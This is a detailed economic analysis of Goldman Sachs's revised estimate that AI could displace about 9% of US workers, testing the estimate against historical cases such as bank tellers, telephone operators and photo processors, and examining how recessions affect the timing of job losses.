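A ratio that is correct for past technology may be wrong for AI. Briggs takes an effect measured per 1% productivity gain and multiplies it by 15, but past data can't show what a sudden 15% gain would do, because the US hasn't had one. His answer, in effect, is that the gain will be gradual. Over ten years, 15% is about 1.4% a year, and he compared the resulting displacement to what happened in the late 1990s and early 2000s. As long as adoption takes about a decade, each year stays close to past experience, and multiplying by 15 is reasonable.

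Multiplying the productivity gain by a constant ratio is much less reliable if the gain comes quickly. Suppose half of it, 7.5%, arrived within two years. At the upper ratio, 4.5% of workers, or more than seven million people, would lose their jobs in that time. They would compete for the same vacancies and spend less while they looked, which could lead to further layoffs at businesses that had never used AI. But companies might be unable to reorganize that fast, and might keep people on while they tried. The first effect seems likely to be larger, so a constant ratio probably understates the damage from a rapid transition.

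The ratio is also hard to measure precisely. At Briggs's rate of 29 million a year, the US economy destroys about 58 million jobs every two years. A 1% productivity gain adds fewer than a million, or less than 2%, and a recession, a trade shock or a change in oil prices could easily add more. The range of 0.5 to 0.6 looks narrow for such a small effect, and the press accounts give no margin of error for it. A ratio of 0.4 would mean 6% of workers are displaced, and 0.8 would mean 12%.

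Recessions make the ratio harder to estimate, because companies often put off reorganizing until business is bad. Suppose a retailer waits for a downturn to install new software, then dismisses 100 people. Perhaps 60 of them would have lost their jobs anyway because sales had fallen. Adjusting for idle staff and machines makes the productivity figures more accurate, but it doesn't separate those 60 layoffs from the 40 caused by the software. If the models count too many recession layoffs as technological, the ratio is too high. Briggs finds larger effects on unemployment when unemployment is already rising, so the standard ratio is at best an average of good and bad years.

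AI also affects different tasks from earlier technology, and the effect on jobs depends on which tasks a technology takes over. Neil Thompson gave Goldman Sachs the example of satellite navigation, which took over the most expert part of a taxi driver's work, knowing the routes around a city. Many more people could then do the job, and wages fell, but the number of drivers grew. A ratio based mainly on machines that replaced clerks and factory workers would have predicted fewer drivers.

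Thompson sees differences that could push the ratio either way. A spreadsheet has a narrow use but never multiplies wrongly, so a company can rely on it for that step without checking the results. AI can attempt almost anything but makes mistakes, so it is more useful as an assistant than working unsupervised. That suggests fewer lost jobs for each 1% of productivity than in the past, though the difference would shrink as AI became more reliable. Thompson also says that AI's similarity to human thinking is a reason for somewhat more worry. A typist whose job disappeared in the 1990s could retrain for other office work that computers couldn't do. If AI becomes competent at most office work at about the same time, displaced workers will have fewer of those jobs to move to.

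The number of displaced workers also depends on how companies obtain their productivity gains. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* describes a survey of nearly 750 corporate executives, whose companies' AI gains came mainly from higher total factor productivity rather than more capital per worker. That supports Briggs's choice of measure in the industry model. But the survey measures output by revenue and links the gains closely to innovation and demand. A company that uses AI to design a better product and sell more of it earns more per employee without needing fewer employees. If much of the 15% comes from gains like that, a ratio from past automation will overestimate the number of displaced workers.

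PIMCO, an investment firm, is more pessimistic about demand. It argues that if the income from AI goes mainly to wealthy owners of capital, who spend a smaller share of any extra income, demand may grow less than it did after the productivity gains of the mid-1990s. In that case, the furniture maker in the earlier example would cut its prices and still not sell enough extra chairs to rehire everyone. The weak period after each gain could then last longer than the two years in Goldman's model. This argument is more about how quickly displaced workers find new jobs than about how many lose their old ones, so it casts more doubt on the unemployment ratio than on the 9%.

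Early evidence suggests that AI may also change the balance between job losses and reduced hiring, which is about three to one in Goldman's ratios. Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) found that by June 2026, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in highly exposed occupations was about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment among similar workers in less exposed occupations. The gap, up from 15% a year earlier, appears to come mainly from reduced hiring. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

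Briggs could reply that companies hire fewer young people while the economy is healthy and that layoffs will follow in a downturn. The Stanford data can't yet rule that out. But if employers keep adjusting mainly through hiring, the 9% figure will overstate displacement and the 3% figure will understate lost hiring.

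## Why the estimate rose from 6–7% to 9%

Until the spring of 2026, Goldman estimated that AI could displace 6–7% of workers. Since June, its estimate has been about 9%. It forecast a 15% productivity gain both times, so the increase must come from the share of workers it expects to be displaced for each 1% gain in productivity. That share was 0.40% to 0.47% under the old estimate, compared with 0.6% under the new one.

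| Date | Workers displaced | Productivity gain | Basis for the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 7% | About 15% | Jobs in which AI could do at least half the work |
| August 2025 | 6–7%, range 3–14% | Around 15% | "Baseline assumption", with a review of over 800 occupations |
| January 2026 | 6–7% | 15% | Past relationship between productivity and job loss |
| March 2026 | 6–7% | Not given | Briggs's base case |
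| June 2026 | About 9% | 15% | Past relationship between productivity and job destruction |
| October 2026 | Up to 9% | 15% | The same relationship, plus a comparison of industries |

The table shows a single increase, although Lichtenberg writes that Briggs "has been raising this number for a while". In early April, Fortune (2026) still gave 6–7%, which it described as Goldman's estimate "for several years", and PYMNTS reported the new figure on 25 June. Fortune had converted the old estimate into roughly 11 million jobs in March, so the revision added about four million. Workforce growth explains almost none of this increase, because the old and new totals both imply a workforce of just under 170 million.

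### Where the 6–7% came from

Goldman's publications suggest two different origins for the 6–7% estimate. In an August 2025 article, Goldman described its review of more than 800 occupations and gave the estimate in the next sentence, which makes it look like the result of that review. But in *How Concerned Should We Be About a Job Apocalypse?*, a January 2026 paper quoted by Edwards, Briggs and Dong wrote that the 15% gain and the historical relationship between productivity and job loss together implied 6–7%.

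In Goldman Sachs' *AI Exchanges* (2025), a podcast episode from 31 July 2025, Briggs said that Goldman's productivity forecasts "have always assumed a 6-7% displacement rate". The assumption goes back to the 2023 paper, which put 7% of workers in jobs that AI would probably replace. Briggs and his colleagues had spent the couple of weeks before the episode reviewing occupations to check whether the rate was still right, and found it "broadly in the ballpark". The historical argument came later as further support.

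A check like this is weaker evidence than a new estimate. If economists already use 6–7% in their forecasts and a new calculation gives 5% or 8%, they can reasonably decide the old number is close enough. The review probably also reused some of the 2023 work, because it required knowing which of a worker's tasks AI could do.

### How Goldman scored 800 occupations

The August 2025 review went beyond measuring exposure to AI. It scored each occupation on four factors to predict whether an employer would need fewer people.

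Repetitive work is easier to automate, so a telemarketer who makes the same call all day is at more risk than someone whose tasks change by the hour. Jobs in which errors are dangerous are at less risk. An airport, for example, can't accept an air traffic control system that is right 98% of the time. Jobs are also harder to automate when their tasks depend on each other. A pharmacist who checks a prescription, questions the patient and phones the doctor uses what she learns at each step in the next, so giving one step to software may save her little time.

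The last factor is the value of the exposed tasks relative to the worker's wages. A bank pays a credit analyst largely to read accounts and judge risk, so software that does both threatens the job. Software that writes a parish newsletter is less of a threat to a priest's job, because parishes employ priests for other work.

Goldman Sachs listed these occupations at the two ends of the scale:

- **Most at risk:** telemarketers, customer service staff, programmers, credit analysts, accountants and auditors, people who proofread or edit copy, and assistants in legal and administrative offices.
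- **Least at risk:** clergy, pharmacists, radiologists, air traffic controllers, photographers, residential advisors and chief executives.

On the podcast, Briggs added teachers and door-to-door salespeople to the safer group. He also said that jobs involving contact with people are safer, because companies had told Goldman they expected to automate back-office work first.

Programmers were a good choice for the high-risk list. According to Bu, Goldman had found by June 2026 that AI coding agents already cost much less than human developers, while other kinds of work still faced more obstacles. Listing photographers as low-risk is harder to defend, because a shop can now generate a decent product picture without hiring one. Briggs said it was too early to be very confident about which occupations AI would replace and which it would make more efficient.

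The wage factor also has a problem, because Goldman treats a job as safer if AI can do only its less valuable tasks. Neil Thompson's account of proofreading, in the June 2026 interview with Goldman Sachs, suggests otherwise. Spell-checkers took over the least expert part of the work and left harder questions, such as how to structure an argument. Proofreaders who could answer these earned more, but there were fewer of them. Automating the least expert part of a job may therefore protect the pay of those who remain while reducing the number of jobs.

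### The 2.5% figure and the range

Goldman also estimated in August 2025 that 2.5% of US employment, or around four million people, would be at risk if existing uses of AI spread across the economy. The calculation assumes that employers cut jobs in proportion to the efficiency gain. For example, if AI lets call centers handle their calls with 10% less work, every call center cuts 10% of its jobs.

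The assumption about employers is pessimistic, since some would use the time saved to serve more customers. But the calculation leaves out any uses of AI that companies hadn't yet learned in the summer of 2025, when only 9.3% reported using generative AI in production in the previous two weeks. Comparing 2.5% with 6–7% suggests that more than half of the displacement in Goldman's baseline depended on later uses, though the comparison is rough because the two figures come from different calculations.

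Under other assumptions, Briggs and Dong's 2025 estimates ranged from 3% to 14%, or 5 million to 23.5 million people in a workforce of 168 million. The June 2026 estimate of 9% falls well within that range.

### From a stock to a flow

The estimate reportedly rose because Goldman changed what it measured. PYMNTS, citing a report by the financial site Seeking Alpha, said the old method measured the stock of unemployed workers and the new one measures the flow of workers out of existing jobs. The Miami Herald described the change similarly in July, but this is only limited confirmation because both accounts seem to draw on the same Goldman research.

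The 6–7% figure was a forecast of how many workers AI would displace, not how many would be unemployed at one time. In August 2025, Goldman expected AI to raise the unemployment rate by half a percentage point, or about 860,000 people by AEI's calculation. In a January 2026 paper, Briggs and Dong expected AI to displace 6–7% of workers, or 11 million jobs, but to raise the number of unemployed people by one million at the peak.

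"Stock" most likely describes the historical evidence behind the ratio. Economists can measure the effect of an earlier productivity gain by how much unemployment rose afterwards or by how many jobs employers cut. For the same event, the rise in unemployment is smaller than the number of jobs cut.

This example is a reconstruction with invented numbers, not Goldman's own calculation. In an economy of 100,000 workers, new technology raises productivity by 1%. Employers cut 100 jobs a month for six months and then stop. Of every 100 people who lose a job, 10 immediately stop looking for work. Each month after that, one in five of those still unemployed finds a new job.

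| End of month | Jobs lost so far | Unemployed because of the technology |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 90 |
| 2 | 200 | 162 |
| 3 | 300 | 220 |
| 6 | 600 | 332 |
| 12 | 600 | 87 |
| 24 | 600 | 6 |

The flow of people losing their jobs is 600, or 0.6% of workers. The stock of those still unemployed peaks at 332, or about 0.33%, because by the sixth month many who lost their jobs early have found work and 60 people have stopped looking. After two years the effect on unemployment has almost gone. These results resemble Goldman's published ratios, including the fading rise in unemployment. Multiplying by 15, for a 15% productivity gain, gives 9% of workers using the flow and 5% using the peak in unemployment.

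Goldman's actual ratios mostly give results below the old estimate of 6–7%. For a gain of 15%, its 2026 unemployment ratio of 0.3 to 0.4 points gives 4.5% to 6%, and the single ratio of 0.3 from August 2025 gives 4.5%. Briggs and Dong may have used a somewhat different measure of job loss in January, or they may have kept a long-standing assumption because the historical results were close to it. The change of measure explains why the estimate rose, but it doesn't fully explain why it had been 6–7%.

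Goldman was asking how many people will have to leave their jobs, and the flow measures this better than the stock does. A government estimating how many people will be claiming benefits next winter should still use the stock.

### "Reallocated" and "displaced"

"Displaced" is the older term, and "reallocated" was a brief departure from it. Briggs referred to a "displacement rate" in July 2025, and Goldman used "displaced" in articles in August 2025 and March 2026. Briggs then used both words in June. This makes for a weak case for Lichtenberg's suggestion that Briggs's language became stronger as the estimate rose, from "reallocated" in June to "displaced" in October.

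The October note also kept the milder meaning, with Briggs still describing people who lose one job and later find another. According to Zhao's Chinese account of the note, up to about 9% of employees "may temporarily leave their current posts".

The 9% estimate is compatible with what Goldman's US economists wrote a year earlier, although Lichtenberg also calls it "a long way" from their position. In October 2025, David Mericle and Pierfrancesco Mei wrote that they were skeptical of bold claims about "very high unemployment". Briggs made no such claim in 2026. In June he expected the unemployment rate to rise by less than one percentage point in any year, even with 9% of workers displaced.

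### What the revision says about AI

The estimate rose because it uses a different way of counting the jobs that earlier technologies destroyed, not because of any new judgment about what AI can do. Briggs would have had the same reason to raise it if AI had not advanced since August 2025.

Goldman's estimate rose because the calculation now multiplies the same 15% by a larger ratio. In June, Goldman published the resulting 15 million figure together with evidence that coding agents had become cheaper than programmers and that more companies were blaming AI for layoffs. None of that evidence enters the calculation. But Bu introduced the figure and the evidence together as a sign that the effect on jobs had moved from prediction to reality, so a reader could conclude that Goldman had raised its estimate because of the new evidence.

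If Briggs had come to expect more from AI itself, he would most likely have changed the size of the productivity gain or the speed of adoption. He kept the gain the same, but his view of the speed may have shifted slightly. In July 2025 he spoke of a transition lasting 10 to 15 years, while the January paper assumed roughly a decade, according to *Don't expect an AI job apocalypse*, a newsletter article about the paper. Goldman has used about ten years since then. In its method, a faster transition spreads the same number of job losses over a shorter period.

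Briggs's most important caveat in 2025 was that his analysis left out artificial general intelligence. He said that if AI began to speed up innovation, the productivity gain would be much larger and AI could probably replace more workers. The 9% estimate measures a flow rather than a stock, but it still leaves out this possibility. It is still based on a technology that raises productivity by 15% and affects workers much as computers did.

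So the change from 6–7% to 9% isn't a trend that points to 12% next year. But the revision matters to anyone planning for the people who lose their jobs. If a state sized its retraining programs for its share of 11 million displaced workers, the new count means it planned for about a quarter too few, even if AI turned out exactly as Goldman expected in 2025.

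## Checking the estimate against 25 occupations changed by earlier technology

The two models behind Goldman's ratio use statistics for the whole economy or for industries, where it is hard to see the effect of any one machine. In the October note, Briggs added a third method. He took 25 occupations in which new technology had made part of the workforce redundant and followed employment in each for the next five years.

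Zhao lists all 25 occupations. About half are office jobs, including typists, data entry workers, bookkeepers, telephone operators and several kinds of clerk. Five are in printing and photography, such as typesetters, proofreaders and the people who develop photographs. The rest are travel agents, insurance underwriters, meter readers, dispatchers, cashiers, longshoremen, film projectionists and bank tellers.

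Employment in these occupations fell by an average of about 25% in five years, or between 5% and 6% a year. Employment of photo processors fell the most, by nearly 60%.

### How the jobs disappeared

An occupation shrinks when more people leave it or fewer people join. Briggs found that the annual separation rate rose in 19 of the 25 occupations, by an average of 3.8 percentage points. The annual hiring rate fell in only 13, by an average of 0.7 points. In 17 of the 25, higher separations explained more of the occupation's decline than lower hiring did.

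Suppose a city has 1,000 typists, and in a normal year 300 leave and employers hire 300. With Briggs's average changes, 338 leave and 293 join, so the city has 45 fewer typists after a year, 38 of them because more typists left. Five years at those rates would remove about 21% of the jobs, reasonably close to the 25% that Briggs found. The match is only rough, because the averages may cover just the occupations in which each rate moved in the expected direction.

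If technology mainly pushes out people who already have jobs, an investor who watches only companies' hiring plans will notice the effect late. Goldman therefore recommends watching AI-attributed layoffs as an early signal, along with separation rates and the number of people in each occupation. Layoff announcements come out sooner than official counts by occupation, which take most of a year to appear.

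The evidence for using layoffs this way is weaker than it looks, because separations include resignations and retirements. If many typists left to train as nurses, that would produce Briggs's result even if no employer announced layoffs.

The hiring rate can also stay the same while the number of openings falls sharply, because it is a percentage of a shrinking workforce. If the number of typists falls from 1,000 to 750 and employers hire 225 a year instead of 300, the hiring rate is still 30%, but 75 fewer people enter the occupation each year. This matters for AI, which so far seems to affect employment mainly by reducing hiring.

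### What a 25% fall implies for the whole workforce

The average fall across the 25 occupations can show how widely losses of that size would have to spread to produce the 9% estimate. It can't confirm the estimate directly, because it isn't tied to any particular gain in productivity.

An occupation that loses 25% of its jobs in five years and 25% of the remainder in the next five has lost 44% in ten years. Losses that large would have to occur in occupations employing about a fifth of the workforce to total 9% of all workers. Goldman's 2023 paper put only 7% of workers in jobs that AI would probably replace. If those jobs shrank by 44%, the loss would equal about 3% of all workers. The other 6% would have to come from jobs in which AI does a smaller part of the work.

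That comparison probably makes the 9% estimate look somewhat too high, because displaced bookkeepers who find other bookkeeping jobs don't reduce the number of bookkeepers. Retirements have the opposite effect, since they shrink an occupation without displacing anyone.

The choice of occupations raises the 25% average. Briggs picked occupations where technology had reduced the need for workers, so Goldman describes the sample as close to an upper limit for the jobs AI affects most. If a technology changed 100 occupations, and 25 shrank by a quarter while the other 75 stayed the same size, the average loss would be about 6%.

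Such a sample leaves out cases like weaving. Power looms eliminated 98% of the labor needed to weave a yard of cloth during the 19th century, yet the number of factory weavers grew because cheaper cloth sold in much larger quantities. In *Toil and Technology*, the economist James Bessen (2015) uses this example to argue that automating most of a job's tasks need not reduce the number of jobs.

The five-year window, however, can understate the eventual loss. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Fastest declining occupations*, the US had 40,400 typists and 3,500 telephone operators left in 2025, and the agency expects both occupations to lose at least another quarter of their jobs by 2035.

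### Photo processors and the choice of date

The result for each occupation also depends on when the five years begin, and official figures for photo processing show how much. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, 2002* lists 52,290 photo-processing machine operators. The bureau counted another 27,360 people who did more precise work, such as editing negatives. The table adds the two groups and continues with the bureau's figures for May of 2006, 2007, 2011, 2020 and 2021.

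| Date | Photo-processing jobs |
|---|---|
| 2002 | 79,650 |
| May 2006 | 74,220 |
| May 2007 | 71,780 |
| May 2011 | 50,570 |
| May 2020 | 8,880 |
| May 2021 | 5,740 |

Digital cameras were already replacing film in 2002, but measuring from that year gives a job loss of only 10% by 2007. Measuring from 2006 gives a loss of 32%. Between 2011 and 2021 the occupation lost 89% of its jobs, equivalent to about 66% every five years. Briggs may have used different data for his figure of nearly 60%, but in these data only a period that extends past 2011 shows a fall that steep.

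The two groups also declined at different times. The number of workers doing precision work had fallen 23% by May 2007, close to the average for Briggs's sample. The number of machine operators had fallen only 3% by then, and 49,550 remained in May 2008.

The steep fall began around the time of the 2007–2009 recession, so technology wasn't the only possible cause. In 2011, more than half of the remaining photo processors worked in department stores, drugstores and other general stores. A store that was losing customers had reason to close its photo counter even if some people still wanted prints. Briggs's results suggest such an effect, since the 25 occupations lost an extra 4% of their jobs for each percentage point that national unemployment rose.

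### Bank tellers

Whether technology appears to have destroyed bank teller jobs depends on the date chosen. US banks began installing cash machines in the 1970s and added them rapidly from the mid-1990s. The machines took over two of tellers' most common tasks, handing out cash and accepting deposits.

Bessen found that the average urban branch needed 20 tellers in 1988 and 13 in 2004. Because branches had become cheaper to run, banks opened more of them to compete for customers, and the number of urban branches rose by 43%. Tellers also spent less time counting cash and more time getting to know customers and selling them financial products, which made the remaining work more valuable to the bank.

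On Bessen's figures, 100 urban branches with 2,000 tellers would have become 143 branches with about 1,860, a fall of 7%, so new branches made up for most of the lost jobs but not all. But nationally, the number of tellers grew from just under 300,000 in 1970 to about 600,000 in 2010, according to the University of Michigan's *Automated Teller Machine (ATM)*. Banks opened new branches partly because of cash machines and partly because lawmakers were relaxing limits on where branches could open.

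The writer David Oks argues that mobile banking gave customers less reason to visit a branch, whereas cash machines had made branches cheaper to run. His essay is excerpted in Marcellus' *Why ATMs didn't kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did*. Tellers could sell loans and build relationships only while people kept coming to the counter.

The US had 502,700 bank tellers in 2016, according to official figures reproduced by CareerPlanner, and forecasters expected it to lose 41,700 of those jobs by 2026. By 2025 it had lost almost four times as many, leaving 339,200, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers*. This 33% fall over nine years is equivalent to about 20% every five years, a little less than the average in Briggs's sample.

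An economist could therefore use tellers as evidence that automation is harmless by starting in the mid-1990s, or that it destroys jobs by starting in 2016. The same problem applies to AI. A customer service department that uses a chatbot to answer easy questions might keep most of its staff for years, then lose them quickly once customers send their own AI agents to sort out a bill.

Reduced hiring also seems to have contributed more to the decline in teller jobs than Briggs's averages suggest. The Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller* reports that teller employment fell by nearly 30% after 2010, while job postings fell by almost two-thirds. Postings are an imperfect measure of hiring, but a drop that large probably reflects a real decline in hiring.

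Banks can also reduce their staff without many layoffs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of tellers to fall by about 4,500 a year until 2035, but it also expects 26,800 openings a year as tellers retire or move to other occupations. With that much turnover, banks could manage the whole decline by leaving some vacancies unfilled, which would not show up in layoff announcements.

### Telephone operators

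Telephone operators provide a better test, because automation reached different cities at different times. Until the 1910s, an operator connected each call by plugging wires into a switchboard. AT&T, then the largest US employer, replaced this work with dial telephones and mechanical switches, which served over half of the US network by 1940.

Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, studied more than 2,800 US cities with populations of up to 100,000. In cities this size, the telephone company usually converted everyone to dial service at once, and 261 of the cities had switched by 1940. They compared changes in employment after the switch with changes in similar cities that still used operators. This gives a much better idea of what would have happened without the technology than Briggs's method, which follows each occupation nationally.

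After the switch, the number of women aged 16 to 25 working as operators immediately fell by 50% to 80%. Nationally, however, the number of operators in the telephone industry rose from about 135,000 in 1920 to 182,000 in 1930, because demand for calls was growing and many cities still connected them by hand. A national study that dated the shock to 1920 would have found a 35% increase in jobs after automation.

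The date of the invention would have been an even worse starting point. Feigenbaum and Gross, in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, found that AT&T took nearly a century to automate call switching, partly because many of its other activities depended on the operators. AT&T had to adapt the company and the machines to each other.

Feigenbaum and Gross also followed individual operators from one census to the next, which isn't possible with Briggs's occupation totals. The working-paper version, Feigenbaum and Gross (2020), reports that women operators whose city switched to dial were 8 percentage points less likely to still be operators ten years later than similar women elsewhere. Most would have left the job by then anyway, so the drop was about a third of the share who would normally have stayed.

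Older operators suffered most. Those over 25 were about 7 percentage points less likely to be working at all a decade later. Many operators who still had jobs had moved into worse-paid occupations. The typical pay of their occupations fell by 5%, while it rose by 8% for operators in cities without the switch.

In a 1933 US Women's Bureau survey, 18 of 78 displaced operators were working for the telephone company again a year later, and 33 had found jobs in other industries, including shops, offices and factories. Many had been unemployed in between and earned less than before.

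Young women who entered the labor market later did much better. Feigenbaum and Gross found that they were just as likely to have a job as young women in cities without the switch, even though one of the most common entry-level jobs had nearly vanished. Most of them took secretarial or restaurant jobs. Secretaries earned about as much as operators, but waitresses earned less, and the youngest women were more likely to become waitresses.

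Much of the growth in secretarial work came in industries that hadn't employed secretaries before, which suggests employers found new uses for workers the telephone company no longer needed. This supports Briggs's expectation that new jobs will appear, though the new jobs offered little help to operators in their thirties. They also depended on the state of the economy, and young women's employment did fall after the switch to dial in the cities that the Great Depression hit hardest.

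## Routine jobs, recessions and the timing of layoffs

Briggs found in decades of US data that new technology displaces few workers while the economy is healthy and many more once it slows. The Great Depression similarly made the switch to dial telephones more harmful. Lichtenberg calls this pattern a bigger finding than the estimate that AI could displace 9% of workers.

The timing of displacements would make a large difference to workers even if the total stayed the same. Spread evenly over ten years, 15 million displacements would come to 125,000 a month. If half of them fell in two recession years, employers would displace about 310,000 workers a month in those years and about 78,000 a month in the other eight.

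### The share of Americans in routine jobs

Briggs's main evidence is a chart of the share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks, secretaries, factory machine operators and mechanics. The share holds steady while the economy grows but falls sharply around four downturns, in the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and never returns to its earlier level.

Economists call a task routine if someone could write rules for it detailed enough for a machine to follow. They also separate cognitive work, done mostly with the mind, from manual work, which gives four groups of jobs.

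| | Routine | Non-routine |
|---|---|---|
| **Cognitive** | Clerks, secretaries, bookkeepers | Managers, engineers, lawyers |
| **Manual** | Machine operators, assembly workers | Cleaners, waiters, care workers |

The sorting is crude because it assigns each occupation to a single category. Mechanics' jobs count as routine, although working out why an engine stalls involves few fixed rules.

The failure of routine jobs to recover after each recession is more informative than the drop during it, because only the recovery shows which losses were permanent. Suppose a town has 1,000 adults, of whom 200 have routine jobs and 400 have other jobs. In a recession, each group loses 20 jobs. Five years later, the other jobs have returned but the routine ones haven't, so the share of adults in routine jobs has fallen permanently from 20% to 18%.

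The chart supports a forecast about AI only if routine jobs disappear mainly in recessions, technology is the reason, and AI has the same effect on jobs that aren't routine in the old sense, such as programming. The chart is evidence only about when routine jobs disappeared.

Other research supports Briggs on that point. Jaimovich and Siu (2020), in *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries*, found that essentially all the job losses in the 35-year decline of middle-skill, routine occupations in the US came in downturns. Economists call this decline job polarization because employment has shifted towards high-skill and low-skill work.

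Jaimovich and Siu linked the loss of routine jobs to jobless recoveries, in which output recovers after a recession but employment is slow to follow. US employment used to grow by a little over 5% in the two years after a recession, but the figure has been just under 1% since 1990, according to data cited by Graetz and Michaels (2017) in *Is Modern Technology Responsible for Jobless Recoveries?* Jaimovich and Siu found that the failure of routine jobs to return after recessions can account for this change.

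Some of the steps in Briggs's chart don't fit this account, though. Jaimovich and Siu treat the 1990 recession as the first with a jobless recovery, but it isn't on Lichtenberg's list of steps. The early 1980s are on the list, although total employment recovered strongly after that slump. Employment also recovered fast after 2020, when governments had closed shops and offices to slow a pandemic. Companies that suddenly lost their customers because of public health orders are poor examples of companies using a slowdown to automate.

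### What a three-point recession would add

Briggs measured the effect of a weak economy in two ways. In his comparison of industries, a 1% technology-driven productivity gain normally raised unemployment by 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points, and by a further 0.1 to 0.2 points when overall unemployment was already rising. Across the 25 occupations he studied, employment fell by an extra 4% over five years for each percentage point that national unemployment rose.

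The table applies these results to a recession that raises unemployment by three points, say from 4.2% to 7.2%. The 2007–2009 recession was more severe, raising the rate by about five points. A productivity gain of 2.8% is roughly what two years of Goldman's ten-year transition would bring, and 5% is what companies might achieve if they made several years of changes in two.

| | Healthy economy | Three-point recession |
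|---|---|---|
| Jobs left after five years in an affected occupation that began with 100,000 | 75,000 | 63,000 |
| Effect of a 2.8% productivity gain on unemployment | 0.8–1.1 points | 1.1–1.7 points |
| Effect of a 5% productivity gain on unemployment | 1.5–2.0 points | 2.0–3.0 points |

The occupation loses 25% of its jobs in a healthy economy and 37% in the recession. The difference probably exaggerates the role of technology. When unemployment rises by three points, about 3% of all jobs disappear, so even an occupation unaffected by automation would usually shrink. The 25% is an average over past periods, some of which included recessions, so the true figure for a healthy economy is probably lower.

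With the 2.8% gain, the recession increases technology's effect on unemployment by 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points, or between 470,000 and 940,000 people in a workforce of 168 million. The recession itself would put about five million out of work, so by this measure AI would make the slump worse by roughly a tenth to a fifth.

Even this extra unemployment needn't come from extra layoffs, because people who lose their jobs in a slump take longer to find new ones. In the invented economy described earlier, one in five unemployed people found work each month, and unemployment peaked at 0.33%. If only one in ten found work each month, it would peak at 0.42%, nearly matching the lower end of Briggs's result with the same number of layoffs.

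The bigger danger is that companies would automate faster in a recession. A 5% gain in two years would add two to three points to unemployment, on top of the three from the recession. Briggs warns that a slowdown would probably "accelerate AI-related automation and job losses". But his estimate of 0.1 to 0.2 points covers only the extra harm each 1% gain does in a downturn, and doesn't show that more of these gains happen during one. The argument that they do rests mostly on the step pattern in the chart and on the reasons companies might have for waiting until a downturn to automate.

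### Why companies might wait for a slowdown

Reorganizing work costs less when business is bad. Suppose an insurer's claims department does work worth $1 million a week in a good year and $600,000 a week in a slump. Installing an AI system and retraining the staff would halve the department's output for ten weeks, costing the insurer $5 million in the good year or $3 million in the slump. If the system will save $4 million in wages, installing it is worthwhile only in the slump.

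Laying people off is also easier in a recession. In November 2026, Lichtenberg described the political writer Richard Hanania's list of reasons a middle manager might keep employees even after AI can produce their reports. For example, managers like having people to share the blame when things go wrong, and don't want to feel like "a bad guy for cutting jobs". Hanania cites these reasons for doubting that AI will eliminate many jobs. But several of them weaken in a recession, when a manager can blame the economy and may lose her own job if she doesn't cut costs.

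In *A recession could test whether AI is truly fueling an economy...*, a column for Fortune, Geoff Colvin (2025) makes a similar argument about the slump that followed the internet boom. According to a summary of the column, bosses had put off layoffs, and the 2001 recession forced them to see how many employees they no longer needed.

Companies under pressure don't always wait for a recession to cut back on labor, however. Goldman's Ronnie Walker found that the companies that talked most about tariffs in 2025 "disproportionately cut job openings", as Fortune (2025) reported, even though the economy as a whole was growing. Some said they would offset their costs by hiring less, reducing headcount or investing in AI. The trigger may therefore be pressure on a company's own profits, which a recession puts on many companies at once. These companies also responded at least partly by advertising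 fewer jobs, which doesn't add to layoff counts.

A serious problem with the idea that companies automate in recessions is that new systems cost money, and companies have less of it when sales fall. Graetz and Michaels found that the use of information technology, like that of other equipment, grows faster in good times than in bad, and that this was as true after 1985 as before. They also cite theoretical work by Ricardo Caballero and Mohamad Hammour, who argued in 1994 that companies can respond to weak demand by putting off new technology, which partly protects existing workers. Caballero and Hammour still concluded that recessions destroy more jobs overall.

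Both sets of findings make sense if companies buy AI in good years and cut staff in bad ones. An accounting firm might give every employee an AI assistant in 2026, when it has plenty of clients and wants to keep all its staff. By 2029 it knows that eight people can do the work of ten, but it might not cut any jobs until a client leaves, and then dismiss two people within a month.

This version is more plausible than one in which companies buy and install everything during the slump, but it is harder to test in advance. For several years, an economy in which companies were postponing layoffs would look much like one in which AI simply helped people do their jobs, with high spending on AI and few layoffs in both.

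### Whether technology caused the losses

The best evidence that recessions speed up technological change comes from job advertisements. Hershbein and Kahn (2018), in *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?*, used a database of nearly all US online vacancies from the years around the 2007–2009 recession. They compared metropolitan areas hit hard by the recession with areas hit less hard. Because the same technology was available everywhere, differences between the areas should reflect the recession.

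Employers in the hard-hit areas raised their skill requirements more, and the gap lasted until at least the end of 2015. Companies and areas where requirements rose more also invested more in equipment. The effect was strongest in routine cognitive occupations such as office work, where wages rose relative to other jobs.

Having plenty of applicants may make employers choosier, but that doesn't explain the rise in wages or investment. A company that receives 200 applications for a clerk's job may ask for a degree just to shorten the pile. But it should stop asking once applicants become scarce, and by the end of 2015 national unemployment had fallen from 10% to about 5%. Hershbein and Kahn also reported, in a 2016 version of their paper, that the change showed up in the people companies employed. Some of it took place within existing companies, and some came from newer companies replacing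 older ones.

The study is less clear about what replaced the routine work. Hershbein and Kahn define the change as one in which "machines and overseas labor" take over routine tasks, and a company that sends its bookkeeping abroad may advertise much the same jobs at home as one that buys software. Their 2016 version contains a hint that machines were involved, because requirements rose more in industries that serve local customers and face little foreign competition. Those businesses would find it harder to move production abroad, though they could still send some office work overseas.

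Hershbein and Kahn studied only one recession in one country, and they measured the skills employers asked for rather than the number of people who lost their jobs.

Graetz and Michaels tested whether the pattern holds elsewhere. Companies in other rich countries bought computers and robots too, and their middle-skill jobs also declined. If technology causes jobless recoveries, those countries should have had them as well. The two economists collected data on 71 recessions in 17 developed countries between 1970 and 2011, covering 28 industries in each country. They compared recoveries up to 1985 with later ones, and measured how routine an industry's work was with this formula:

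routine intensity = log [routine ÷ (abstract × manual)]

The routine score is high for jobs that require nimble fingers and keeping to precise limits, such as operating a machine to a set tolerance. The abstract score covers mathematics and responsibility for planning, and the manual score covers eye, hand and foot coordination. An industry therefore ranks high if its jobs are repetitive and need little planning or physical coordination. Finance, retail and several kinds of manufacturing ranked near the top, and education and transportation near the bottom.

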